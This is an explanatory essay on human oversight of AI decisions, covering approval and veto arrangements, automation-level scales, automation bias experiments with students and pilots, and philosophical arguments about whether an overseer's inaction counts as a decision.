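# Accepting or Overriding an AI Decision: Action and Inaction in Human Oversight

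## What a human overseer of an AI system can do

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The person might be a radiologist who checks the bleeds a program has marked on a head scan, a recruiter who reads an algorithm's ranking of candidates, or a programmer whose coding agent (an AI system that carries out many steps on its own) stops for permission before running a command. Each of these overseers can *accept* the system's choice by letting it take effect, or *override* it by replacing, reversing or blocking it.

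Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They divide it into monitoring, which means comparing the system's behaviour with some benchmark, and intervening, which can mean correcting an output, halting the process or passing the case to someone else. Because oversight must be deliberate, a bank employee who happens to notice an odd refusal on a colleague's screen is not overseeing the system. In their model, an overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk and then decides what to do, which can include leaving the system alone.

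### Why institutions want an overseer

The obvious reason for a human to oversee an AI system is to catch errors. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, add that oversight keeps someone accountable and preserves human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives. The law also requires oversight in some fields, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

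Human oversight can serve some of its purposes without serving others. A bank that has a clerk check its credit model's decisions gets someone who may notice that the model has misread an income figure. It also gets someone to hold responsible for the decision, and the applicant gets a person who looked at the file. Only the first of these benefits depends on the clerk being good at spotting mistakes. A clerk with ten seconds per file can still take the blame for a bad refusal, and the bank can still tell the applicant that a person decided. According to Gaube and colleagues, the most serious danger of poorly designed oversight is that it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, and so creates an illusion of control.

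### One loan refusal under three arrangements

Suppose a bank's AI system reads loan applications and recommends refusing one of them. The bank could involve its clerk in at least three ways.

Under *approval before action*, a bank's AI system drafts a refusal but sends it to the applicant only after a clerk approves it. Aviation researchers call this management by consent. Under a *veto*, the system sends the refusal in an hour unless the clerk stops it, which is called management by exception in aviation. Under *monitoring*, the system sends refusals all day while the clerk watches them on a dashboard and can stop any more from going out.

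Suppose the clerk reads the file and sees no reason to object. Under approval the clerk then clicks to approve the decision, while under the veto or monitoring the clerk does nothing. The clerk's judgment and the letter the applicant receives are the same in all three cases. The three arrangements differ in their *default*, the outcome that follows if the overseer does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the clerk does nothing | "I see no reason to object" | Blocking the refusal |
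|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The refusal waits | A click | Withhold the click |
| Veto | The refusal goes out after an hour | No movement | Stop it within the hour |
| Monitoring | Refusals keep going out | No movement | Halt the stream |

Whether a clerk accepts or blocks an AI decision by doing nothing depends on the arrangement. Under approval, where the decision takes effect only if the clerk approves it, the clerk can block a loan refusal by doing nothing. This is not much help to the applicant, since the application could stay pending indefinitely and granting the loan would take a further step.

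The arrangements also leave different records. A click is recorded with a time and a user name. Under the veto, a clerk who read the file carefully and found nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never read it, unless the bank logs something else, such as which files the clerk opened.

Another drawback of monitoring in this example is that halting the stream delays every refusal behind the suspect one, including the sound ones. It also does nothing about letters already sent.

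### In the loop and on the loop

People who write about AI usually describe human oversight by where the human stands in relation to a "loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three separate fields. In aviation, it meant a person who prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, a person who authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, a person whose feedback helps to train the model. The phrase therefore now covers people with very different powers.

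*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common way of sorting human oversight into three roles. A human *in the loop* approves each decision, which is slow and tends towards rubber-stamping when the volume is high. A human *on the loop* monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, but this relies on vigilance, which fades. A human *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews performance in aggregate, and so notices harm to individuals late.

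Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a sharper test based on what would happen without the person. If the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. By this test, the clerk with the approval button is a gate, while the clerk with the veto and the clerk at the dashboard are switches.

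The awkward case is a clerk who watches closely and deliberately lets a refusal go. If the refusal needed the clerk's sign-off, Baum and Laux count the clerk as a gate, however routine the sign-off was. If it did not, the letter would have gone out anyway, so the watching made no causal difference to it. In their view, the watching still certifies the refusal and means that a defective refusal *would have been* stopped. This seems right, but the second claim holds only if the clerk was paying attention and could have recognised a defective refusal, and the letter is not evidence of either.

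A gate doesn't guarantee attention either. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which reports on a three-month study of oversight interfaces, says that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all. The causal test shows whether a decision needs the clerk's click, but not whether the clerk thought before clicking.

In Baum and Laux's scheme, a person's position depends on the process. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for route choice. A bank might likewise require a person to confirm every refusal but let the system grant loans unaided.

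An overseer's control also depends on timing. Someone who can step in before a decision takes effect can still change it, while someone who reads the logs afterwards can only change how the system treats future applicants. The clerk at the dashboard could be in either position. If each letter leaves the bank at the moment it appears on the screen, the clerk is reviewing decisions that have already taken effect, though it may not feel that way.

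### Sheridan and Verplank's scale

The best-known attempt to classify such arrangements predates this AI vocabulary. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the aim was to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

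The original table ran to three pages, and most readers know it from a condensed list, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it presents a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. The rest of the scale runs as follows:

- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
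- Level 6: it gives the human a restricted time to veto before it goes ahead.
- Level 7: it goes ahead and then always informs the human.
- Level 8: it informs the human only if asked.
- Level 9: it informs the human only if it decides to.
- Level 10: it decides everything and ignores the human.

Approval before action is therefore level 5 and the veto is level 6, in the middle of the scale. Baum and Laux object that the step between them is unlike the others because it changes the kind of role the human has. At level 5 the system waits for approval, so a clerk with no objection has to click. At level 6 the system acts unless the clerk stops it, so a clerk with no objection does nothing. The scale measures how much authority the machine has, so this change looks like one more increment.

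Condensing the list also changed level 6. In the original, as Johnson and colleagues show, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The later list allows only "a restricted time to veto". An hour may be plenty for one loan file, but if two hundred refusals arrive in that hour, the clerk has eighteen seconds for each, even though the wording of the bank's rules hasn't changed.

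Monitoring fits the scale less well because Sheridan and Verplank's title for the table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", while a day's refusals involve hundreds of steps. Level 7 comes closest, but it does not mention a power to halt anything. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table lists no "stop" function even at level 6, where the description implies one.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. If the human has no other way of learning what the options are, gathering them may matter more than selecting among them, even though selecting seems to give the computer more authority. The same applies to a clerk at level 5 who sees only the figures that the credit model has put on the screen. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected, and he wrote in his book that the scale was never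 meant to guide designers. It is useful for naming arrangements, but probably for little else.

### Four outcomes

Whatever the arrangement, the system's choice is right or wrong and the overseer accepts or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrongful override |
| **System is wrong** | Wrongful acceptance | Correct override |

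The clerk makes a *wrongful acceptance* by letting the AI's refusal stand when the applicant could have repaid, and a *wrongful override* by granting the loan when the applicant could not have. Whether a decision is wrongful depends on the standard the bank is supposed to meet, which may include more than repayment. For example, a refusal could be a sound prediction and still rest on unlawful discrimination.

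Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues that something is wrong until the evidence seems strong enough to intervene. In signal detection terms, a wrongful acceptance is a miss and a wrongful override is a false alarm. An overseer can always avoid one of these errors entirely by committing the other. For example, a clerk who approves everything never makes a wrongful override but accepts every wrong decision.

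Counting the errors an overseer catches is not enough to judge the overseer. Suppose a bank's AI system issues a hundred refusals, ten of them mistaken. If the clerk accepts them all, the bank makes ten errors. If the clerk instead overrides twelve, six of which were mistaken, then four mistaken refusals stand and six correct ones are overturned. The bank still makes ten errors, even though the clerk caught more than half of the system's mistakes. Whether the bank is better off depends on which kind of error does more harm, and to whom. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard of effectiveness therefore requires oversight to reduce both the risks from the AI system and the risks that human intervention introduces.

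In lending, a bank that learns only from its own records will tend to notice wrongful overrides of an AI's refusals more than wrongful acceptances. If an overseer wrongly overrides a refusal, the bank finds out when the borrower stops paying. But when the overseer accepts a mistaken refusal, no loan is made, so there is no repayment record to reveal the mistake.

The table also applies only to yes-or-no choices. When the system picks a drug dose or rewrites a file, the overseer can correctly reject its choice but replace it with something worse.

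### Automation bias and the problem of watching

One route to wrongful acceptance is *automation bias*, which means using an automated aid's output in place of one's own search and checking. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Acceptance alone does not show automation bias, since the system may be right and the overseer may have checked.

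*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why it is hard to monitor automated systems such as process plants and flight decks. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is working. Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also decay without use, so an operator who must take over in an emergency may have become a novice again. Where the computer weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". She still expected people to stay in such systems, partly because the public would not accept high-risk ones without a human component.

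Of the three clerks, the one at the dashboard is closest to Bainbridge's operator. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. The parallel with lending is imperfect because the clerk's screen is full of refusals, of which only the mistaken ones are rare, while the half-hour figure comes from studies of displays on which little happened. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and contend that prolonged use wears down the abilities that oversight requires. This extension is plausible but not established, since theirs is a position paper and they call the evidence for agents "emerging".

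## When doing nothing counts as a decision

Suppose the bank's log lists a loan refusal with the word "accepted" beside it. When that entry appeared, the clerk could have been in any of four states:

- *Endorsement after checking*: the clerk compared the income figure with the applicant's payslips and concluded that the refusal was right.
- *Agreement without checking*: the clerk saw the refusal, reckoned that the model is usually right and let it go.
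- *Acquiescence despite doubt*: the clerk suspected that the model had misread the payslips but let the refusal go anyway, perhaps because the manager dislikes overrides.
- *Not having noticed*: the clerk was on the phone and never saw the refusal.

All four leave the same entry under a veto. Requiring approval before action is little better, because a clerk who selects forty drafts and approves them together has approved refusals that nobody read.

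*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a similar point about people who follow AI advice on their own lives. Someone who accepts a recommendation, or fails to appeal against one, can appear to others to have made a choice. Ji borrows the word "drifting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit to describe entering a future through inertia or the momentum of a procedure. Ji is writing about larger decisions, such as choosing a career, but a clerk working through a queue of files can also drift.

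### Frankfurt's coasting driver

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen. On Donald Davidson's influential account, a person flips a switch intentionally only if a suitable desire and belief caused the movement, such as wanting light and believing that the switch would provide it. This account is hard to apply to a clerk who lets an AI's refusal stand, because there is no movement for a desire to cause.

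Harry Frankfurt proposed an alternative in *The Problem of Action* (1978). As Di Nucci explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Frankfurt thought that what matters is whether a movement is under the person's *guidance* while it happens. His example is a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. The argument that he still guides the car goes as follows:

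1. Whether a movement is a person's action depends on whether the person guides it as it happens, and not on what caused it beforehand.
2. A person guides a movement if he stands ready to correct it should it go off course. The corrections need not actually occur.
3. The driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively.
4. So the car moves under his guidance, although he does nothing to it.

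The readiness to intervene has to be the person's own. A person's pupils correct for fading light by widening, but the person doesn't guide that movement.

Premise 2 is the contentious one. Di Nucci defends it by pointing out that if control were something a person does, explaining action in terms of control would be circular. So there must be a passive kind of control that a person can have without exercising it. He also calls the coasting an action. The argument about overseers doesn't need that further claim, since the refusal can be under the clerk's guidance when it leaves the bank even if nobody would say the clerk sent it. This is an advantage, because *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes the existing attempts to explain action through guidance.

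Alfred Mele, who defends the causal view, objects that the driver must want or intend to coast, and that this desire or intention could cause the coasting. Di Nucci replies that the driver might intend only to get home, which coasting doesn't prevent. Similarly, a clerk who intends to stop bad refusals doesn't need a separate intention about each good one.

Di Nucci adds an argument from Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who fails to save a drowning child. According to Sartorio, he fails to jump in because he never formed an intention to jump, not because he formed an intention to stay out. If she is right, a refusal stands in all four states because the clerk did not form an intention to stop it, so it would be no use looking for an intention to accept. The states differ in what the clerk would have done if the refusal had been wrong.

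### Five conditions for an overseer

Frankfurt's two requirements are being prepared to intervene if necessary and being in a position to do so effectively. For an overseer, they contain at least five conditions. Removing these conditions one at a time shows what each contributes.

If the driver is asleep, the car may follow the same path down the hill, but nobody is guiding it. The driver lacks *awareness*, and so does the clerk on the phone. Awareness doesn't require attention to everything, since a driver who is awake ignores most of the road but would still notice a swerve. Similarly, a clerk who skims a file might notice that a salaried applicant's income is listed as zero but miss an income that is 10% too low.

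Suppose the driver is awake and competent but doesn't know where the car is supposed to go. She can keep it on the road, but she can't tell a wrong turn from a right one. She has no *standard* to judge by, so she can't tell when "if necessary" applies. A clerk who sees a credit score and the word "refuse" but doesn't know what would make a refusal mistaken has the same problem.

*Ability* is more controversial. If the brakes and steering have failed without the driver's knowledge, he is prepared to intervene but would not succeed. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023) describes a more exotic version that Mele devised, in which a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver if he ever decided to intervene. He never decides to, so the demon never acts. Mele concludes that the driver is coasting purposively even though he could not have intervened. Carter responds by rejecting all cases of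 this type.

Frankfurt could hardly have given that answer, because his *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969) had made such cases famous. He argued there that a person may be responsible for what he does even when he could not have done otherwise. In *Frankfurt versus Frankfurt* (2011), Di Nucci contends that this argument is incompatible with the guidance view. An overseer, though, may be responsible for a decision without being able to stop it. A clerk who studies a discriminatory refusal and endorses it, unaware that the stop button is broken, may well deserve blame, but the applicant still has no protection.

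*Time* is a separate condition because a clerk may have a working button to stop a refusal but no time to check whether the refusal is right. If the system issues two hundred refusals an hour and the clerk needs two minutes to compare the payslips for each, the clerk can check only thirty of them. The clerk could also stop any of the other hundred and seventy, but only by guessing.

The last condition is *readiness*. Mele imagined a reckless driver who has decided to keep coasting no matter what, and so coasts purposively without being prepared to intervene. Carter replies that being prepared only means being able. In Carter's version, the driver is heading for a cliff when he finds his family standing across the road, and he brakes. This shows that resolutions can break, but being able to intervene is too lenient a test of oversight. A clerk who has resolved to accept every AI decision might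 still stop a refusal addressed to the clerk's own mother, but that gives other applicants very little protection. It seems better to treat readiness as a matter of degree and ask which mistakes would lead the clerk to act.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a similar list without drawing on Frankfurt. It holds that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. It adds that how much knowledge or power they need varies with the context. Ability and time belong under causal power, awareness and a standard under epistemic access, and readiness mostly under fitting intentions. Self-control is an addition, which Faas and colleagues explain as acting autonomously and staying attentive. An exhausted clerk might fail to do this even if they meet every other condition.

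There is some evidence that people's sense of their own position follows these conditions. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports cannot show how much control anyone had.

Of the four states, endorsement after checking is an exercise of control, provided that the stop works and the check could have exposed the mistake. Not having noticed is not an exercise of control, and the two states in between are harder to classify.

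A clerk who agrees without checking the file has decided to trust the model, with hardly any judgment of the individual application. That can be a sensible policy, for instance if the clerk has reviewed a few hundred past refusals and found them sound. But the clerk's agreement doesn't depend on what this applicant's payslips show, so the clerk can catch only mistakes that are obvious at a glance.

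Acquiescence covers two kinds of clerk. One weighs the doubt, finds it too slight to act on and lets the refusal stand, which is endorsement with less confidence. The other is sure the refusal is wrong but keeps quiet for fear of the manager. This second clerk has awareness, a standard, ability and time, and lacks only the readiness to use them. Nobody in the four states has more clearly made a decision, yet the applicant would have been no worse off if no one had reviewed the refusal. Whether an overseer made a decision is therefore a separate question from whether the overseer's presence protected anyone.

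### Doing harm and allowing it

Even if an overseer can decide by doing nothing, that might be less serious than deciding by acting. Many philosophers accept the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, according to which doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Fiona Woollard illustrates it in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* with a rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. The rescuer may drive past a third man in the path of a rolling boulder if stopping would mean that the two die. Pushing a boulder onto the third man to clear the road seems impermissible, although in both cases one man dies and two live.

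A loan refusal is a poor test of the doctrine because it looks like withholding a benefit. Suppose instead that the bank's AI system, which freezes accounts for suspected fraud, proposes to freeze an innocent customer's account. She would lose access to money she already has.

Three accounts of the distinction between doing and allowing harm treat the clerk differently. For Philippa Foot, a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that leads to it, or by keeping that sequence going when it would have stopped. A person allows harm by failing to stop the sequence or by removing an obstacle that would have held it back. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, asked whether the person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or an inaction. Woollard develops Foot's account and thinks it matters whose obstacle the person removes. For example, a man might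 take a safety net from under someone jumping out of a burning building because he needs it to save his wife. He merely allows harm if the net is his own, but does harm if it belongs to the jumper.

Applied to the clerk, the accounts give these results:

| | Veto: the clerk lets the freeze go ahead | Approval: the clerk clicks to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Foot | Allows harm | Allows harm, if the click only lifts a hold |
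| Quinn | Allows harm, unless the freeze serves the clerk's purpose | Does harm |
| Woollard | Allows harm | Does harm if the hold belongs to the customer; otherwise allows it |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses the example behind Quinn's exception. You are on a train, hurrying to save people from drowning, and you see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the people who are drowning. Quinn thinks that you kill the person on the track without acting, because the train is acting as your agent. On his view, you would not have killed anyone if you had failed to stop the train for an unrelated reason and would not have minded someone else stopping it. By this reasoning, a clerk who reads the file and lets the freeze run because he wants it to take effect does harm, while a clerk who never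 looked merely allows it. It is odd to rank the first clerk as worse, since he took more care.

Under Foot's account, the clerk who clicks could argue that the system started the freeze and the click only removed an obstacle. But the same reasoning would excuse many people who shoot someone. As the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, pulling the trigger of many guns also works by removing a barrier, and nobody thinks that a person who shoots someone has merely allowed a death.

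On Woollard's account, the bank needs to know whom the hold is for. If the bank has promised customers that a person will confirm every freeze, the hold is arguably the customer's protection. If it is an internal procedure for catching software faults, it is probably the bank's to lift. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book, objects to her reliance on "normal presuppositions". That reliance is awkward for software because the people who design the screen also help to decide what is normal. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard argues that driverless cars differ from human drivers in ways that affect how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that how it applies to designers and users depends partly on conventions that people have yet to establish.

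So the distinction survives when a designer chooses which response needs a movement, but the movement is a poor guide to it.

### Swapping the default

A more direct approach is to reverse the default, keep everything else the same, and ask whether anything morally important has changed. Suppose two banks use the same fraud system, and at ten o'clock it recommends freezing a customer's account at each bank. At the first bank, the freeze takes effect at eleven unless a clerk presses a key, while at the second it takes effect only if a clerk presses a key. Both clerks read the file and notice that the suspicious payment went to the customer's landlord. The first clerk does nothing and the second presses the key, so both accounts are frozen and neither customer can pay the rent.

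The customers suffered the same loss, the clerks knew the same facts, and either clerk could have prevented the loss with almost no effort, so it is hard to see what moral difference a keystroke makes. James Rachels made a similar comparison in 1975. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought that Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

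The conclusion is broader than the example supports. Shelly Kagan objected that a factor can matter in some pairs of cases but not all. Quinn objected that the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify harm, and that two unjustified harms can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. He compared this with the police, who need less justification than a neighbour to enter your home without permission, though an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Under either objection, the clerks could still be equally at fault, since neither clerk has any justification for letting the freeze happen.

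One obvious difference between the banks is that if both clerks had fallen asleep, the first customer would have lost access to her money and the other would not. Frances Kamm holds that, outside cases with several sufficient causes, the correct baseline for doing and allowing is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. Here the baseline is a software setting, and whoever at the bank chose it decided whether customers or the bank should bear the loss when a clerk is inattentive. That difference is important, but mostly for judging the designer. The clerk who sat still was awake, and Jonathan Bennett observed that "I could have prevented it, but I did not" is nothing like having had no part in the matter.

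The view that a keystroke makes a moral difference has better support in a pair of examples from Quinn. In one, dust will settle on a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill unless Henry moves. In the other, any movement by Henry will set off the explosion. Quinn thinks Henry may stay still in the first example if that is necessary to save five other people, but may not move in the second to save five. Moving does seem worse here. But Bennett describes someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by keeping still, which looks like doing harm. So stillness alone can't excuse Henry, and it also matters that he has nothing to do with the explosive.

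Pressing a key can also make a statement. If "confirm" means "I have reviewed this and agree", a clerk who presses it despite serious doubt makes a false statement as well as letting the freeze through. But a bank could give silence the same meaning by telling clerks that an unstopped freeze counts as reviewed. Whether the clerk makes a false statement therefore depends on the meaning the bank assigns, not on whether the clerk presses a key.

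The test is limited because it holds the clerks' knowledge fixed. In a working bank, reversing the default would change how many files clerks open and how carefully they read them, so the test cannot show which default a bank should choose. People may also feel that the two clerks differ. Psychologists have measured such a tendency, which they call omission bias, but its existence doesn't show that the feeling is right.

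### Why an overseer is not a bystander

Someone could accept all of this and still insist that people are entitled to do nothing. Most of us do not spend our days preventing other people's losses, and few of us think we must.

The best explanation of that entitlement does not extend to overseers. Woollard argues in *If This Is My Body* that something genuinely belongs to a person only if that person has special authority over it. On her account, people are therefore protected against harm by others and also permitted to allow some harms, because someone who always had to use their time and body to meet strangers' needs would not really own either. Kamm likewise thinks that letting someone die can be easier to justify partly because the alternative is to interfere with the agent. But the clerk took the job and the bank is paying for the hour, so pressing the key requires only what the clerk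 has already agreed to give.

Ordinary judgments about roles fit this. A parent who fails to feed a child has behaved appallingly by doing nothing. Foot remarked that an actor who doesn't turn up will generally spoil the performance, not merely allow it to be spoiled. In each case the person was supposed to do something, and doing nothing was a failure to do it.

A role can also include a duty to notice. Frankfurt (2008), in *Inadvertence and Moral Responsibility*, discusses the intuition that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they did not intend. A passer-by who never saw a child struggling in a swimming pool can appeal to this intuition, but a lifeguard who was looking at a phone cannot, because watching the pool was the lifeguard's job. The clerk who missed the freeze is closer to the lifeguard, and may be at fault despite having had no control over that particular freeze.

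This duty has limits. *Don't blame me* notes that moral responsibility typically requires both a causal connection to the outcome and enough understanding of the situation. A clerk with eighteen seconds per file will usually lack that understanding, even if the job description requires it. Much of the responsibility then moves to the manager who set the pace, though a clerk who knows that the checks are impossible should probably tell someone.

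The clerk owes the customer a judgment about the account freeze, and sometimes the right judgment is to leave it in place. This duty does not require intervening as often as possible. A clerk who blocks a correct freeze also fails in the role, because a thief may then empty the account.

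## Omission errors and commission errors with automated aids

In automation research, a bank clerk who lets the fraud system freeze an innocent customer's account makes a commission error, and a clerk who misses a stolen account because the system never flagged it makes an omission error. The definitions come from the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who studied automated cockpits with NASA in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, defines an omission error as missing a problem "because an automated aid fails to detect it". A commission error is obeying the aid "at the expense of verifying it" or "in spite of contradicting indications" from other sources.

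From the names, a reader might guess that an omission error means failing to override the system and a commission error means overriding it wrongly. That would be a misreading, as the fraud system shows:

| What the system does | What the clerk does | In automation research | In terms of accepting and overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent about a stolen account | Never looks at the account | Omission error | Wrongful acceptance |
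| Proposes to freeze an innocent customer's account | Lets the freeze happen without checking | Commission error | Wrongful acceptance |
| Proposes to freeze a stolen account | Blocks the freeze | No name | Wrongful override |
| Rightly stays silent about an account | Freezes it anyway | No name | Wrongful override |

Omission and commission errors are both forms of over-reliance. Skitka and Mosier studied what happens when people rely too heavily on an aid, so they didn't need a term for relying on it too little. This matters when someone uses their scheme to judge an overseer, because a clerk who rejected every account freeze the system proposed would never make a commission error, even if thieves emptied the accounts.

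The difference between omission and commission errors doesn't depend on whether the person physically acts, either. A clerk makes the same commission error by clicking to approve the system's wrong decision or by failing to veto it before it takes effect. An omission error can also involve a click, for example when the system misses a suspicious account and the clerk clicks to sign its report that it found none.

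### Cases that the definitions leave open

The definitions suit an aid that advises a person who then acts. They are harder to apply to a system that acts by itself while the overseer watches. Suppose the system freezes an innocent customer's account and the clerk at the dashboard does nothing. The system gave the clerk no directive, because it didn't need the clerk to act. But it failed to detect a problem, its own mistake, which suggests an omission error.

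It seems best to ask what the clerk relied on. If the clerk never opened the file because no alert appeared, the clerk made an omission error. If the clerk read the message "account frozen, suspected fraud" and took that as reason enough, the clerk made a commission error by using the system's conclusion in place of a check. In both cases the clerk wrongfully accepted the freeze.

An explicit all-clear is also hard to classify. In one of Skitka's scenarios, a car's gauges show an overheating engine while its computer checks every engine function and finds nothing wrong. A driver who keeps driving has missed a problem the computer did not detect, but has also followed an automated message despite contrary evidence. Commission error is probably the better label, since the driver has seen the gauges.

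Some wrongful acceptances fit neither category. A clerk who compares the payslips carefully and is fooled by a good forgery has not relied on the system. A clerk who is sure that a freeze is wrong but accepts it for fear of the manager is harder to classify. Read literally, Skitka's definition makes this a commission error, because the clerk goes along with the system despite contradicting indications. But *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes both errors as the result of using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This clerk has done the seeking and processing, and gives way out of fear.

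Neither "omission error" nor "commission error" covers a clerk who follows a *correct* directive without checking it. This clerk behaves just as badly as one who makes a commission error, but the system happened to be right. Researchers can count the errors only by planting failures in the aid and seeing who fails to catch them.

### Students in a simulated flight task

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew a flight simulation with a computer aid to people who flew it without one. According to Skitka's NASA report, 80 undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 such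 events.

Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
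| Missed events, of the six that the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid noticed 97% of the six unreported events, while students with it noticed about 59%. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives 65%, which does not fit the mean she reports.) The comparison makes the omission result convincing because it shows that students could easily notice these events without an aid. Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed every one.

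Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity should set off alarm bells about modern cockpit design, but the last row of the table shows that the students with the aid did better overall. The aid gained them about eleven correct responses on the ordinary events and lost them about six on the twelve events where it failed. If people behaved the same way whatever the aid's error rate, the aid would start to do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five. In practice, they would probably learn to check more if the aid failed more often. A simple count also treats every event as equally important, which is hardly true in a cockpit.

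The students underrated the aid but still relied on it too much. On average they guessed that it reported 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, when both true figures were 94%. An overseer who says "I never really trust the system" may be sincere and still not be checking it.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission and commission errors. Skitka's report adds that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations behind this claim seem to show the opposite. Students who made fewer errors estimated that the aid failed more often. The analysis included only 39 students, so neither reading deserves much confidence.

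Skitka's next experiment tested whether adding a second person or telling people to check the aid would reduce these errors. The 144 students did the same kind of flight task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Some crews were told they *could* verify the aid's directives, and others that they *must*. A third group was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

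On average, the crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" made a detectable difference. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary instructions. It did not reduce omission errors, a result Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their published account of two-person crews. A likely reason is that a directive from the aid can remind people of their training, and they get no such reminder when the aid gives no directive.

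The evidence that a second crew member doesn't help is less conclusive. The study split 96 crews among twelve combinations of conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems while they watched the screen.

These experiments are also a limited guide to professional oversight. The participants were students earning course credit, and nothing bad happened if they missed a gauge. They had used the aid for only about an hour, whereas an overseer may have used a system for years. Each student met only six events of each kind, so one error changes that student's error rate by 17 percentage points. The planted failures were still more frequent than failures in real equipment. A pilot might fly for months without one, which could make the pilot less watchful than the students.

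### Airline pilots and a false engine fire

Mosier and colleagues ran a similar test with professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew simulated flights that included opportunities for both kinds of error. In the best-known event, the computer warned of an engine fire that the other engine indications did not support. A pilot who shut down the working engine because of the warning alone made a commission error.

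When the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. For an engine fire, such a cue might be an abnormal engine reading. The pilots apparently believed the warning and later recalled the evidence that would have accompanied a real one.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on overseers' own accounts. A clerk might accept a freeze because the system flagged the payment as suspicious. If an auditor asks for the reason a month later, the clerk may honestly recall an unfamiliar payee when the payee was the customer's landlord. A note written at the time would be better evidence, but not proof, because it could already contain the mistake.

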